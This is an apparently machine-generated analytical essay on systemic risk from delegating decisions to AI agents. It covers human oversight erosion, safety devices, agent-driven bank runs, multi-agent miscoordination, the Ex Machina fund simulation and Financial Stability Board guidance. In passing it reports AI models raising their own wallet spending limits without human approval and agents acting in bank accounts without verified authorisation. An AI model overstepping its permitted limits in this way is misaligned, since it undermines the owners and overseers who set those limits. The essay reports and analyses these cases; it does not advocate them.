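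Bainbridge reasoned from other researchers' studies and didn't measure how much worse supervisors do than hands-on operators. Measuring that would require experiments on people taking over from automation. The studies she cited also had mixed results. One found that people controlled a single process better by hand but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her argument to current AI agents: "Oversight degrades the overseer." Overseers can lose their skill when they have too little to do. Asking them to approve more of an agent's steps isn't a simple cure, because they may stop paying attention. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who receive too many requests may start approving them by rule of thumb.

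Another response is to change when people supervise. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that the more a firm automates, the less anyone can monitor without defeating the purpose of automating, so supervision shifts to planning beforehand and learning afterwards. But planning requires the foresight that supporters of delegation say nobody has. A firm needs less foresight to limit the damage from a fault than to predict the fault. For example, an automatic cap on Knight's total position could have stopped the orders even if everyone at the firm had forgotten Power Peg.

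### Safety devices that add complexity

If supervisors can't be relied on, designers can add alarms, backups and automatic checks, but Perrow argued that these are also parts, which can fail and can affect other parts in ways nobody planned. A system with 20 parts has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs that might interact. Most pairs never do, but somebody has to find out which ones do. Adding five safety devices raises the number of pairs to 25 × 24 / 2 = 300, so 25% more parts produce 58% more pairs to check.

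Perrow collected examples of safeguards that caused failures in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. A short circuit in a safety device had drained a Ranger spacecraft's power by the time the spacecraft reached the moon. At NORAD, the North American air-defence command, equipment constantly sent command posts a test message to confirm that the line worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. A faulty 46-cent chip changed the zero to a two, and bomber crews started their engines. Headquarters had no display showing the messages it sent.

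At Three Mile Island, so many alarms sounded that operators had to turn some off. They didn't trust the backup cooling system because it might leak. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox told operators at similar plants to keep the emergency cooling running. Perrow reported that this advice proved dangerous at another plant within months, and that the instructions went back to something closer to the old ones.

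Accident histories make safety devices look worse than they are, because they record the accidents that devices caused but leave out most of the ones they prevented. Perrow himself accepted that safety and backup systems help prevent accidents. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), he later advised designing them in from the start because, he said, add-ons cause a disproportionate share of accidents. A firm that deploys an agent and later adds a second agent to check it would be going against that advice.

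In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) agree that redundancy can cause accidents. They cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But they think Perrow was too pessimistic because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts, and these changes often reduce complexity.

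### When moving the risk is an improvement

The amount of risk can change when it moves. Suppose a reviewer at a bank checks 200 of an agent's decisions a day. If 1% are wrong, she sees two errors a day, stays alert and catches 90% of them, so 0.2 errors a day get through. Now suppose a better agent gets only 0.01% wrong. She sees an error about once in 50 working days and, let's say, becomes so inattentive that she catches none. Then 0.02 errors a day get through, a tenth as many as before. The bank is better off even though its oversight has failed, unless the errors that get through now cost more than ten times as much on average.

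Bainbridge's argument suggests that errors might do more harm after delegation, because the cases left to people tend to be unusual. But it gives no reason to expect the extra harm to exactly cancel the benefit.

Risk may also move to where it is easier to control. A bank can have a second person check one software installation, but not everything that 200 clerks do. Knight didn't require such a check, and the SEC found that a written procedure requiring one could have averted its loss. Knight's reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when another system kept using test data after an exercise, and it made changes only to prevent that mistake from recurring.

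Air traffic control is a more encouraging case. Dulac and colleagues attribute its safety to deliberate decoupling. Controllers work in separate sectors with limited handovers, and aircraft keep far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous, which requires spare airspace and time. Perrow agreed that better organisation and technology had reduced both complexity and coupling in the system.

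Bainbridge thought some emergencies should be handled automatically. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. When a failure develops within seconds, too fast for a person to respond, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the system. An aircraft in flight can't stop, whereas a trading router usually can, although the firm still has to deal with the positions it holds. Moving risk to the supervisor is therefore most dangerous in systems that can't pause safely.

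### What would show a move without a net gain

Fewer routine errors would fit either an improvement or a mere relocation. The five quantities can help to tell them apart.

| Quantity | What a move without a net gain would look like |
|---|---|
| How often parts fail | Routine errors fall, while failures in updates, links between agents and supervision rise |
| How far failures coincide | More of them go back to one design decision or one update |
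| Size of the loss | The average loss per failure rises at least as steeply as the number of failures falls |
| Time left to intervene | It drops below the time that supervisors need to find the cause |
| Who bears the loss | More of it falls on people who don't share in the savings |

Whether the expected loss has fallen depends on the first and third rows. If failures fall to a tenth of their former number but the average loss per failure rises tenfold, the expected loss is unchanged. The comparison has to include losses to suppliers, customers and other firms as well as to the firm that delegated, or it will leave out the losses that have moved.

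Knight's loss by itself doesn't pass this test. If handling the same orders manually had led to errors costing $10,000 each, Knight's $460 million loss would equal 46,000 of them, or about 18 every trading day for ten years. That isn't absurd for a broker of Knight's size, so automation may have saved it more than it lost that morning. But a broker can absorb 18 small losses a day more easily than one enormous loss. The SEC found that the loss left Knight with significant capital problems, and Knight combined with another firm within a year. A fair comparison has to count that damage too, especially if other firms depend on the one that fails.

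Disasters are too rare to supply enough data, so some of it has to come from near misses. US aviation has had a confidential system for reporting them since 1975. NASA supervises it, and people who report have immunity except in extreme cases. Perrow wrote that it received over 4,000 reports a year. Firms that use agents could record how often a supervisor stopped an agent in time, how long that took and how many other agents had the same fault.

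They could also test supervisors directly. Bainbridge warned against making a working system fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it, so such tests should be run in a simulator. This can show whether supervisors have become slower at finding known faults, but not how they would cope with faults the simulator's designers haven't thought of.

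## The case that agents create new systemic risk

Other critics argue that delegation creates dangers that didn't exist while people made the decisions, and they worry mainly about how agents affect one another. If the agents of a million savers emptied a sound bank in ten minutes because a rival had raised its interest rate, they would have done something the savers could hardly do by hand. By contrast, when an agent misreads a rule that clerks used to misread, the danger has only moved.

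### Two ways to classify the risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), sorts failures by the agents' goals and whether the agents are meant to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways to reach it, as when two approaching drivers swerve to the same side of the road. Conflict happens when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and no worse for the rest. Collusion happens when agents that should compete cooperate instead. One of the report's examples is algorithmic collusion among German petrol stations.

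Hammond and colleagues then list seven factors that can lead to such failures:

- information asymmetries, when one agent knows something that another doesn't
- network effects, when a small change in the agents or their connections greatly alters what the whole group does
- selection pressures, when training or competition favours agents that behave badly
- destabilising dynamics, when agents that adapt to one another fall into feedback loops
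- problems of commitment and trust, when agents can't make believable promises
- emergent agency, when a group gains abilities or goals that none of its members has
- multi-agent security, when connections between agents give attackers new openings

Several factors can contribute to one event. For example, the report links the US flash crash of 2010 to both network effects and destabilising dynamics.

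Hammond and colleagues exclude risks that a single AI system could pose in essentially the same way. The remaining risks go beyond those of a single agent, but they aren't necessarily new, since people also collide, start wars and fix prices. They acknowledge that their seven risk factors aren't specific to AI. Showing that delegation adds risk therefore also requires comparing the agents with the people who did the job before.

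In an experiment for one of the report's 13 case studies, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to follow US driving rules and pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another to follow Indian rules and pull over to the left. A separate model described each traffic scene to both. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for copies without the extra training.

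Each specialised copy followed the rules it had learned, so testing it alone might well have found nothing wrong. But Hammond and colleagues chose rules that clash, and two human drivers taught those rules might have blocked the ambulance too. The agents without specialised training did much better, which complicates the usual advice to use different agents so that their errors don't correlate.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may make worse by pursuing their own objectives more effectively. They acknowledge that groups of advanced agents are still rare and often work in controlled settings such as automated warehouses. They almost entirely leave out the benefits, which could include greater robustness. Their report explains well how agents could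 fail together, but readers can't tell from it whether delegation raises or lowers the total risk.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, studies emergent risks, meaning effects on a whole system that nobody could deduce from the behaviour of its parts. It uses an existing typology of emergent behaviour to examine which types could harm large parts of society. These harms include slow damage, such as the polarising effect of social media, as well as sudden collapse.

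One study looks for systemic risks from agents in earlier literature and in two scenarios of its own. In the first, a smart grid uses software to help match electricity supply to demand. Agents that trade power might herd and make prices swing, or keep prices high without any explicit agreement. Agents with different designs might interact chaotically, and some might develop forms of communication that nobody gave them. In the second scenario, agents in a welfare system end up implicitly scoring citizens.

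Darius and colleagues based the scenarios on recent research into intelligent systems, so the scenarios are more than guesses, but they don't establish how likely an outcome is. The researchers also caution that risks depend on the domain, because a financial collapse involves a pattern of interactions that probably occurs nowhere else. If that is right, a flash crash in the stock market is weak evidence about what agents would do to a power grid.

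### Agents that connect separate sectors

Some critics fear that agents will carry a failure from one sector into another. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a late-2025 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, opens with a fictional disaster set in July 2028. A minor bug disables a company that manages traffic for many of the largest internet services. The services' agents start servers at other cloud providers, whose own agents mistake the surge in demand for a possible cyberattack, lock out new customers and slow down existing ones.

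Companies that have their own on-site servers then switch to them. Electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Millions of cloud-dependent self-driving vehicles pull over, trapping ambulances and fire engines. Meanwhile, retail investors' agents trade on the unusual price movements until the authorities temporarily close every market.

Only the beginning of the scenario has a clear precedent. The essay compares the first bug to those behind the large internet outages of October and November 2025. Software that moves work to spare servers or limits suspicious traffic is also familiar, but the essay gives no case in which these responses triggered each other on such a scale. It also gives no precedent for computing failures leading to blackouts, or for blackouts leading to blocked ambulances, and it concedes that experts could quibble with the details.

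The power step looks particularly weak. If 2,000 companies each switched on servers that use 100 kilowatts, demand would rise by 200 megawatts. That is less than the output of a large power station, and grid operators keep reserves in case one suddenly fails. The disabled provider might also be using less electricity than usual. The scenario would therefore require either far more servers or a local network with very little spare capacity.

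The essay's argument rests on the variety of possible sequences, not on this one. Any single long sequence is improbable, even when each step is plausible. If each of five steps has a 30% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. But if an outage could start 300 different sequences, each independent and with the same probability, the chance that at least one would finish is 1 − (1 − 0.3⁵)³⁰⁰, or about 52%. Real sequences aren't independent, because many would share a step such as the lockout by other cloud providers, and fixing that step would prevent many of them at once.

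Sectors also depended on one another long before anyone used agents. The August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada stopped trains and, in some cities, water pumps. Agents could add connections that work without human approval and become active only under stress, so engineers may not know about them until a crisis. The essay suggests that AI companies test how different models interact and publish the results. Such tests would help with clashes between the models, but they probably wouldn't reveal a connection that depends on how a cloud provider and a power utility have each set up their agents.

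### Bank runs that take minutes

The second mechanism is that agents could leave a bank too little time to respond when customers lose confidence. Banks lend out much of what their customers deposit, so they can't repay everyone at once. A bank facing heavy withdrawals has to sell assets or borrow before its cash runs out. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned on 16 November 2026 that agents could leave too little time for this (*Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, 2026).

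Until now, customers have had to order each transfer themselves. According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), the Fed's Barr said that an agent could instead notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money immediately. If many customers had similar agents, a bank run could develop within minutes, faster than banks can manage their cash or regulators can step in. His warning covered agents that act with the customer's permission, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

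Barr also said that major banks have already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation or confirmation that the actions matched the customer's instructions, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Infobae notes that he named no banks and gave no figures. These attempts show that agents are reaching bank accounts, but they weren't runs. CNA reports that 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed for its latest stability report cited AI as a salient risk. They were worried about cyberattacks, complex financing and falling share prices, so the figure is weak evidence of a risk to deposits.

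The evidence that technology can speed up a run is better. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten* points out that phone banking and social media made withdrawals considerably faster when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected to lose about $100 billion more the next day, for a total of roughly 85% of its deposits. People did this without agents, so very fast runs aren't new. But the authorities closed the bank on a Friday and had the weekend to arrange a guarantee for its depositors. They wouldn't have that time if agents emptied a bank within minutes on a Tuesday morning.

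Agents can make a bank run out of cash sooner even if only some customers use them. Suppose a bank has a million accounts of £10,000 each, £10 billion in total, and holds £2 billion in cash. After a rumour, customers without agents withdraw 1% of their original deposits every hour, while agents empty their owners' accounts within five minutes.

| Share of accounts with agents | Withdrawn by agents | Time until the cash runs out |
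|---|---|---|
| 0% | £0 | 20 hours |
| 10% | £1 billion | about 11 hours |
| 15% | £1.5 billion | about 6 hours |
| 20% | £2 billion | 5 minutes |

The example assumes that all the agents react to the same rumour and that the payment system lets them move everything at once. Customers' agents don't work this way today. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositor inertia make it unlikely that an agent will soon sweep all consumers' deposits out of their banks. Inertia is a good reason to expect slow adoption, but it offers less protection once people have delegated the job of moving their money, because the agent does the work they used to put off.

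AI agents already make payments elsewhere. BTC-ECHO cites reports that AI systems have triggered more than 138 million transactions through x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Most were tiny payments for computing power or access to AI models, so they don't show that savers will trust agents with their deposits.

A more direct safeguard is to limit what agents can do. If the bank let each agent move no more than £1,000 in any 24 hours, the agents in the last row could withdraw only £200 million. Even if their owners also withdrew money by hand at the same pace as everyone else, the cash would last about 18 hours. But the bank has to enforce the limit itself. Researchers from Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on digital wallets from the payments company Circle without human approval, according to BTC-ECHO.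 The bank also has to know which transfers come from agents, and the cases Barr described suggest it may not.

Barr wants strict authentication, technical limits on agents and explicit consent for each action. If a customer has to approve every transfer, the agent only advises, and some of the human delay returns. That delay might be short, though, if a million phones display the same warning and each customer only has to tap once.

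Deposit insurance removes much of the reason to run. In the United States it generally covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and more than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured. Most ordinary savers are below the limit, so the retail customers in Barr's warning have less reason to flee than the businesses that left Silicon Valley Bank. Their agents might even calm a run by checking the insurance limit, which a frightened person might not do. Insurance does less to stop agents from seeking higher interest, because they can safely move insured money to a weaker bank that pays more. The bank they leave then has to find cash or raise its own rates.

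### Competition that makes delegation hard to reverse

Some critics expect competition to make it very difficult for regulators to get firms to return decisions to people, even if regulators see these dangers coming. Hammond and colleagues predict that agents able to act and adapt on their own will have an advantage over systems with people in the loop.

Suppose two banks each choose whether to delegate. Delegating saves a bank 1 unit a year. If only one bank delegates, it also takes business worth 3 units from the other. But each bank that delegates makes a market-wide failure more likely, and that added risk costs each of the two banks an average of 1 unit a year. The table gives bank A's result first and bank B's second.

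| | B keeps people | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people | 0, 0 | −4, 3 |
| A delegates | 3, −4 | −1, −1 |

A and B each do better by delegating, whatever the other does. Both therefore delegate and lose 1 unit each, when they would have stayed at 0 if neither had delegated. Neither wants to stop alone, because its result would fall from −1 to −4. Both would gain if a regulator made them stop together.

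The conclusion depends on the size of the shared cost. If each bank's decision to delegate cost both banks only 0.2 units, each would end up with 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and competition would have spread a useful technology. With the other numbers unchanged, competition leads both banks to delegate at a loss when the shared cost is between 0.5 and 4 units. Above 4, neither bank would delegate. The table also leaves out losses to anyone other than the two banks, so the public could be worse off even when both banks gain.

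Returning decisions to people may also become harder with time. A bank that has dismissed 200 payment clerks can't replace them in a week, and its remaining supervisors lose practice, as Bainbridge warned. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to whole societies, arguing that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people to work and take part. If AI gradually replaces human labour and judgement, people lose this source of influence, and voting and consumer choice may also become less effective. Losing influence in one area can reduce it in another, for example when economic power shapes political decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could be practically irreversible, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

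This goes beyond the usual meaning of systemic risk, because payment systems and power grids could keep working throughout. It matters here because people can take back delegated decisions only while they still have the power to insist on it. But Kulveit and colleagues infer most of the sequence from how institutions work, and a sceptic can answer that voters and governments will notice the change and act well before they lose control.

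So far, competition hasn't forced financial firms to grant agents broad autonomy. Only two of the 105 firms in the UK survey reported doing so, and Barr said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes. The critics' argument fits older trading software better. Adrian (2026) told the European Central Bank's annual forum that models already drive a large part of the trading in equities, currencies and government bonds. A firm that went back to placing all those orders by hand would struggle to compete. Adrian also expects generative AI to let firms withdraw disappointing strategies more quickly, but a firm that replaces one automated strategy with another still leaves the decision to software.

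A sceptic's best answer is that regulators can bind all competitors at once, so no firm has to give up its agents while its rivals keep theirs. Regulators can also reduce agents' authority without abolishing it, for example by capping transfers. But national rules don't bind firms abroad, so countries can face the same choice as the two banks. This is less of a problem in retail banking, where a foreign bank usually needs local permission to compete for deposits, than in markets where traders can easily move their business abroad.

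## The case that the outcome depends on design and institutions

Some people expect delegation to the same agent to reduce systemic risk in one system and increase it in another, depending on how engineers have built the system and who runs it. *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability* (Naked Capitalism, 2024), a column by the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, argues that AI could make financial crises more frequent and severe, or could help to stabilise the system if the authorities prepare for it. Much of the reasoning behind such views comes from an older dispute about whether good organisation can make dangerous technology safe.

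### Perrow, the reliability researchers and Sagan

Perrow thought better organisation couldn't make a technology safe if it was both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so everyone has to follow central orders at once. He saw no way for one organisation to do both, and recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons instead of trying to manage them better.

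In the 1980s a group at Berkeley, including the political scientist Todd La Porte and the organisational researcher Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to run hazardous operations safely. They observed US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Carrier crews landed jets on a crowded deck, close to fuel and explosives, yet seldom had serious accidents. The researchers found that crews followed rank in routine work, but when something went wrong, whoever knew most about the problem made the decision.

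The psychologist Karl Weick, who worked with Roberts, and his colleagues later described a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on deck. Aircraft in the air had to divert to bases on land until the crew found it. The next day the seaman received a commendation at a formal ceremony.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of US nuclear weapons. He chose it as a hard test for Perrow's theory because the forces were disciplined and well funded. They had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, but Sagan found many close calls. In January 1968, a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule air base in Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber circling there to watch the base's early-warning radar, so commanders could tell an attack from a broken communications link. If a bomb had exploded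 at the base, commanders could have mistaken it for an attack, which was the error the flight was meant to prevent.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history better, partly because units that feared blame hid their mistakes and so learned little from them. La Porte objected that his group had described how a few unusual organisations worked and had never claimed that good organisation would prevent every accident.

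The two sides can attribute the same clean record to good organisation or good luck. Roberts suggested calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but didn't. With no failures in 10,000 independent chances, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A payment agent might make 10,000 decisions in an hour, but decisions made by one model in such a short time are hardly independent, and an update to the model makes the earlier record less relevant.

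Perrow's theory implies that a firm shouldn't delegate in a complex, tightly coupled system, however good its governance, unless it loosens the coupling first. The reliability researchers' findings are more encouraging, but the organisations they admired relied on constant practice and prompt reporting of mistakes. Bainbridge explained that delegation can gradually reduce this practice.

Agents might also ease Perrow's contradiction, because they can act locally and immediately while obeying limits set at the centre. This works for disturbances that the centre foresaw when it set the limits. For others, the firm still needs somebody who can improvise.

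### Leveson on safety as control

Leveson thinks it is a mistake to focus on reliability, because parts can all work reliably and still produce an accident, as the three data-centre agents would have done on their hot afternoon. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens when nothing enforces a constraint the system needs, such as "never hold more shares than the firm can pay for".

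Every controller, whether a person or a program, needs a goal, a way to act, a model of what it controls and feedback to keep that model up to date. Controllers also have controllers above them. At a bank, for example, a manager oversees the agent, a board oversees the manager and a regulator oversees the bank. Each level sets limits for the level below and receives reports from it.

Leveson lists four ways in which a controller's commands can be unsafe:

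- the controller doesn't give a command that the system needs
- it gives a command that causes harm
- it gives the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops a command too soon or continues it too long

Knight Capital's router failed in the last way on Leveson's list when it kept trading after customers' orders were complete. Someone using the list could have asked in advance what would make the router stop, even without foreseeing that a technician would fail to update a server.

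On this account, a firm can safely replace a clerk with an agent if something still enforces every constraint and the necessary feedback still arrives. This gives engineers more practical guidance than Perrow did. But someone first has to write down the constraints, and no one is in charge of doing that for a market of several thousand firms.

### Two kinds of agent in the same fund

If the outcome depends on design, two kinds of agent with the same task should affect stability differently. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested this with a simulated mutual fund.

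The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem now, for 1 unit, or stay until the fund's investments mature. The other 20 always stay. The strength of the economy is a number θ between 0 and 1, and staying pays 2θ if nobody redeems. To pay out 1 unit early, however, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 units, and those who stay bear the loss. If *W* investors redeem, staying pays

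2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 others do. An investor who expects a run should therefore join it. Below θ = 0.5, redeeming is best whatever the others do, and above about 0.77, staying is best. Between those values, a run can happen just because people expect one.

Anand and colleagues gave the 30 decisions to two kinds of agent. The first kind, Q-learning agents, learn by trial and error, updating their estimate of the reward from each action as they go. They trained for 500,000 rounds, experimenting less over time, and the researchers repeated the training 25 times. The second kind were 30 separate calls to DeepSeek's R1, a language model that reasons before it answers. Each call received the same written description of the game, and the researchers ran the full set of 30 calls three times.

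Q-learning agents and language-model agents both behaved as theory predicts when θ was very low or very high. In the middle range, the Q-learning agents all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The language-model agents split, although they had identical instructions and the researchers had set randomness to the minimum. Some expected the other agents to stay, some assumed that redeeming was as likely as staying, and some planned for the worst case.

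The researchers then added default risk. The fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. The language-model agents behaved much as before, but the Q-learning agents kept redeeming until θ reached roughly 0.85. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.60 on average if nobody redeems and 1.05 if everyone else does, so the Q-learning agents lost money by redeeming and also made the fund less stable.

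This happens because of how the agents learn. After each round in which an agent stays, its new estimate is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest payoff. Suppose its estimate at θ = 0.8 is a correct 1.60. Five defaults in a row lower it to 0.94, below the guaranteed payoff of 1 from redeeming. The chance of this in any given five rounds is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so it is likely to happen at some point in a long training run. If the agent has almost stopped experimenting by then, it is unlikely to discover that its estimate is too low.

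Information also made a difference. When each language-model agent received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, all 30 reasoned that investors would redeem below some threshold, and their behaviour came close to the theory but didn't match it exactly in every round. In one round at θ = 0.55, with readings that could be off by up to 0.05, 16 agents redeemed, whereas the paper's formula gives an average of about 22.

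The fund's design mattered too. When a defaulting fund returned 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the point at which Q-learning agents stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2, to below 0.77. Anand and colleagues suspect that longer training would eventually bring the bias back.

Holding more liquid assets also helps, at least in theory. If the fund has to sell only 5% more than it pays out, instead of 25%, a self-fulfilling run is possible only between θ = 0.50 and about 0.54. At 35%, the range extends to 0.97. Redemptions by language-model agents followed this pattern closely. But Q-learning agents facing default risk redeemed at almost every value of θ when their readings were precise, so more liquid assets made little difference to their behavior.

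This is good evidence that the kind of agent matters and that safeguards can work better for one kind than another. It doesn't show whether either kind would be safer than people, because Anand and colleagues compared the agents with economic theory, not with human investors. They also didn't mix the two kinds in one fund, as a real market would.

### Five conditions

Based on the arguments above, five conditions could determine whether delegation makes a system safer. Each suggests something a firm or regulator could measure before delegating a decision.

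| Condition | Delegation is safer when | What to measure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of authority | The firm can absorb the worst loss the agent is able to cause | The largest payment, position or load the agent can reach before an outside limit stops it |
| Reversibility | Someone can undo an action before others rely on it | The share of actions that staff can undo, and how long this takes |
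| Slack | Spare cash, capacity or time covers the agent's mistakes | How long the system can run after a failure before the failure spreads |
| Diversity of agents | Agents don't all make the same mistake at once | How often agents at different firms choose the same wrong action in a test |
| Working fallback | People or simpler software can take over | The time a switchover takes in a drill, and how much work the fallback can handle |

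The conditions can partly substitute for one another. A bank can't always recover a payment sent to the wrong account, but this hardly matters if the agent can send only £50 a day. An agent that can commit a bank's entire cash reserve needs a lot of slack, or a way to reverse its decisions within minutes.

Institutions can easily overrate a fallback they haven't tested. Suppose a bank's agents process 60,000 payments an hour, and the bank keeps 20 trained clerks in case the agents fail. If each clerk can handle 30 payments an hour, they can process 600 in total, or 1% of the usual number. If 5% of payments are too urgent to wait, the clerks could process only a fifth of the urgent ones. A drill would reveal this shortfall, which the bank might miss when reading its contingency plan.

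Diversity is the least straightforward condition, because whether it helps depends on whether the system needs agents to coordinate or act independently. Agents that differ may avoid making the same mistake but fail to coordinate, as happened with the copies of GPT-3.5 that learned different countries' driving rules. In *Ex Machina*, disagreement between the language-model agents prevented a full run in some cases where theory allows one, but also made withdrawals harder to predict.

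### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board has turned some of these conditions into guidance. Its consultation report of 10 June 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, proposed 12 practices for financial firms. The Board published the final version on 15 October, with stronger recommendations on agents than in the draft, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

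The Financial Stability Board gives the most attention to the scope of an agent's authority. CNA reported at the time that the June draft called for limits on what agents can do and for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size. The final version asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, but it doesn't set a universal monetary threshold. It also calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the amount of oversight should depend on how important and risky a use is, and on the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

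The Board also dropped a suggestion that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The revision is sensible because a control that works on employees may depend on their fear of dismissal or their sense of what a manager obviously meant. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the final report also notes that new tools or prompts can change an agent's actions and capabilities. A firm that measured the five conditions at launch would have to measure them again after such a change.

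The other conditions get less attention in the June draft. Its twelfth practice covers risks from outside suppliers, including concentration and business continuity, which bear on diversity and fallback. But a bank can examine its own dependence on a supplier without knowing how many other banks would lose the same service if that supplier failed. The draft's summary of the 12 practices doesn't mention reversibility or slack.

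The practices are not legal rules either. The Board described them in June as a menu and said it did not intend them as an international standard. The law firm Skadden, in its briefing on the draft, *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects them to influence supervisors anyway. GFMA (2026), an association of financial firms, asked the Board to keep to general principles rather than prescriptive requirements. General principles would let a small broker and a global bank use different controls, but would also make it harder to tell whether either had done enough.

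### Predicting failures and paying to prevent them

The obvious objection is that "it depends" can explain any outcome, because people can decide afterward whether the right conditions were in place. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins was among the critics who raised a similar problem with Perrow's theory. He complained that complexity and coupling had no clear measures, which makes it easy to find both after an accident.

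The view that the outcome depends on design and institutions can be tested if someone records the relevant conditions before deployment and predicts which systems will fail. Researchers could then check whether firms that give agents wide authority, keep little slack and leave fallbacks untested suffer larger failures than other firms with similar workloads. If they didn't after enough time, the list of conditions would be wrong or incomplete. This test needs records from many firms, including records of near misses.

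A firm can measure four of the conditions largely by itself, but measuring diversity requires information about other firms. Anand and colleagues want regulators to collect data on the types of AI that market participants use and how those systems were trained. This would be a useful start, although their experiment suggests that a register of models wouldn't be enough. Identical copies of R1 disagreed, and they redeemed less often when the researchers described the same game without mentioning investments. Regulators would also need to test how agents behave with the instructions that firms give them. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) proposes a more direct measure, a fragility metric for cases where wealth-management agents sell at the same time.

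Even good measurements won't help if nobody pays to act on them. Suppose a reserve costs a bank £2 million a year. It reduces the bank's own expected losses by £1.2 million and those of other banks and customers by £3 million. The reserve is worth having because it reduces expected losses by £4.2 million in total, but the bank would be £0.8 million worse off for holding it.

Firms have a reason to limit an agent's authority, since they bear much of the loss if it goes wrong. This may help explain why so few firms in the UK survey reported giving agents broad autonomy. They have less reason to pay for slack or diversity that mainly protects others. Their incentive to pay for fallbacks is somewhere in between, and only a minority of firms in that survey had tested a plan for leaving their cloud provider.

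Some firms neglect even the controls that would protect them. The FCA found that some had deployed AI tools before establishing clear governance, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). When problems emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. The FCA published these findings as examples and gave no figures, so it is unclear how common the problem is. It expects firms to apply the existing rules and doesn't propose new ones.

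A regulator could give the bank a reason to hold the reserve by charging it more than £0.8 million a year for operating without one, or by making the reserve a condition of using agents in the payment system. Either way, the regulator would have to decide how large the reserve should be, which depends partly on how many other banks' agents might need cash at the same time.

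## Whether agents' errors cancel out or coincide

The reserve a bank needs depends partly on whether other banks' agents make the same mistakes as its own. If one agent keeps £2m too much cash and another keeps £2m too little, the second bank can borrow from the first, but if both keep £2m too little, neither bank can lend to the other.

Central banks worry that agents' errors could coincide. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all respond in the same way to similar prompts (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the Federal Reserve's Barr voiced a similar concern in November about traders who use a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data.

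### The risk floor

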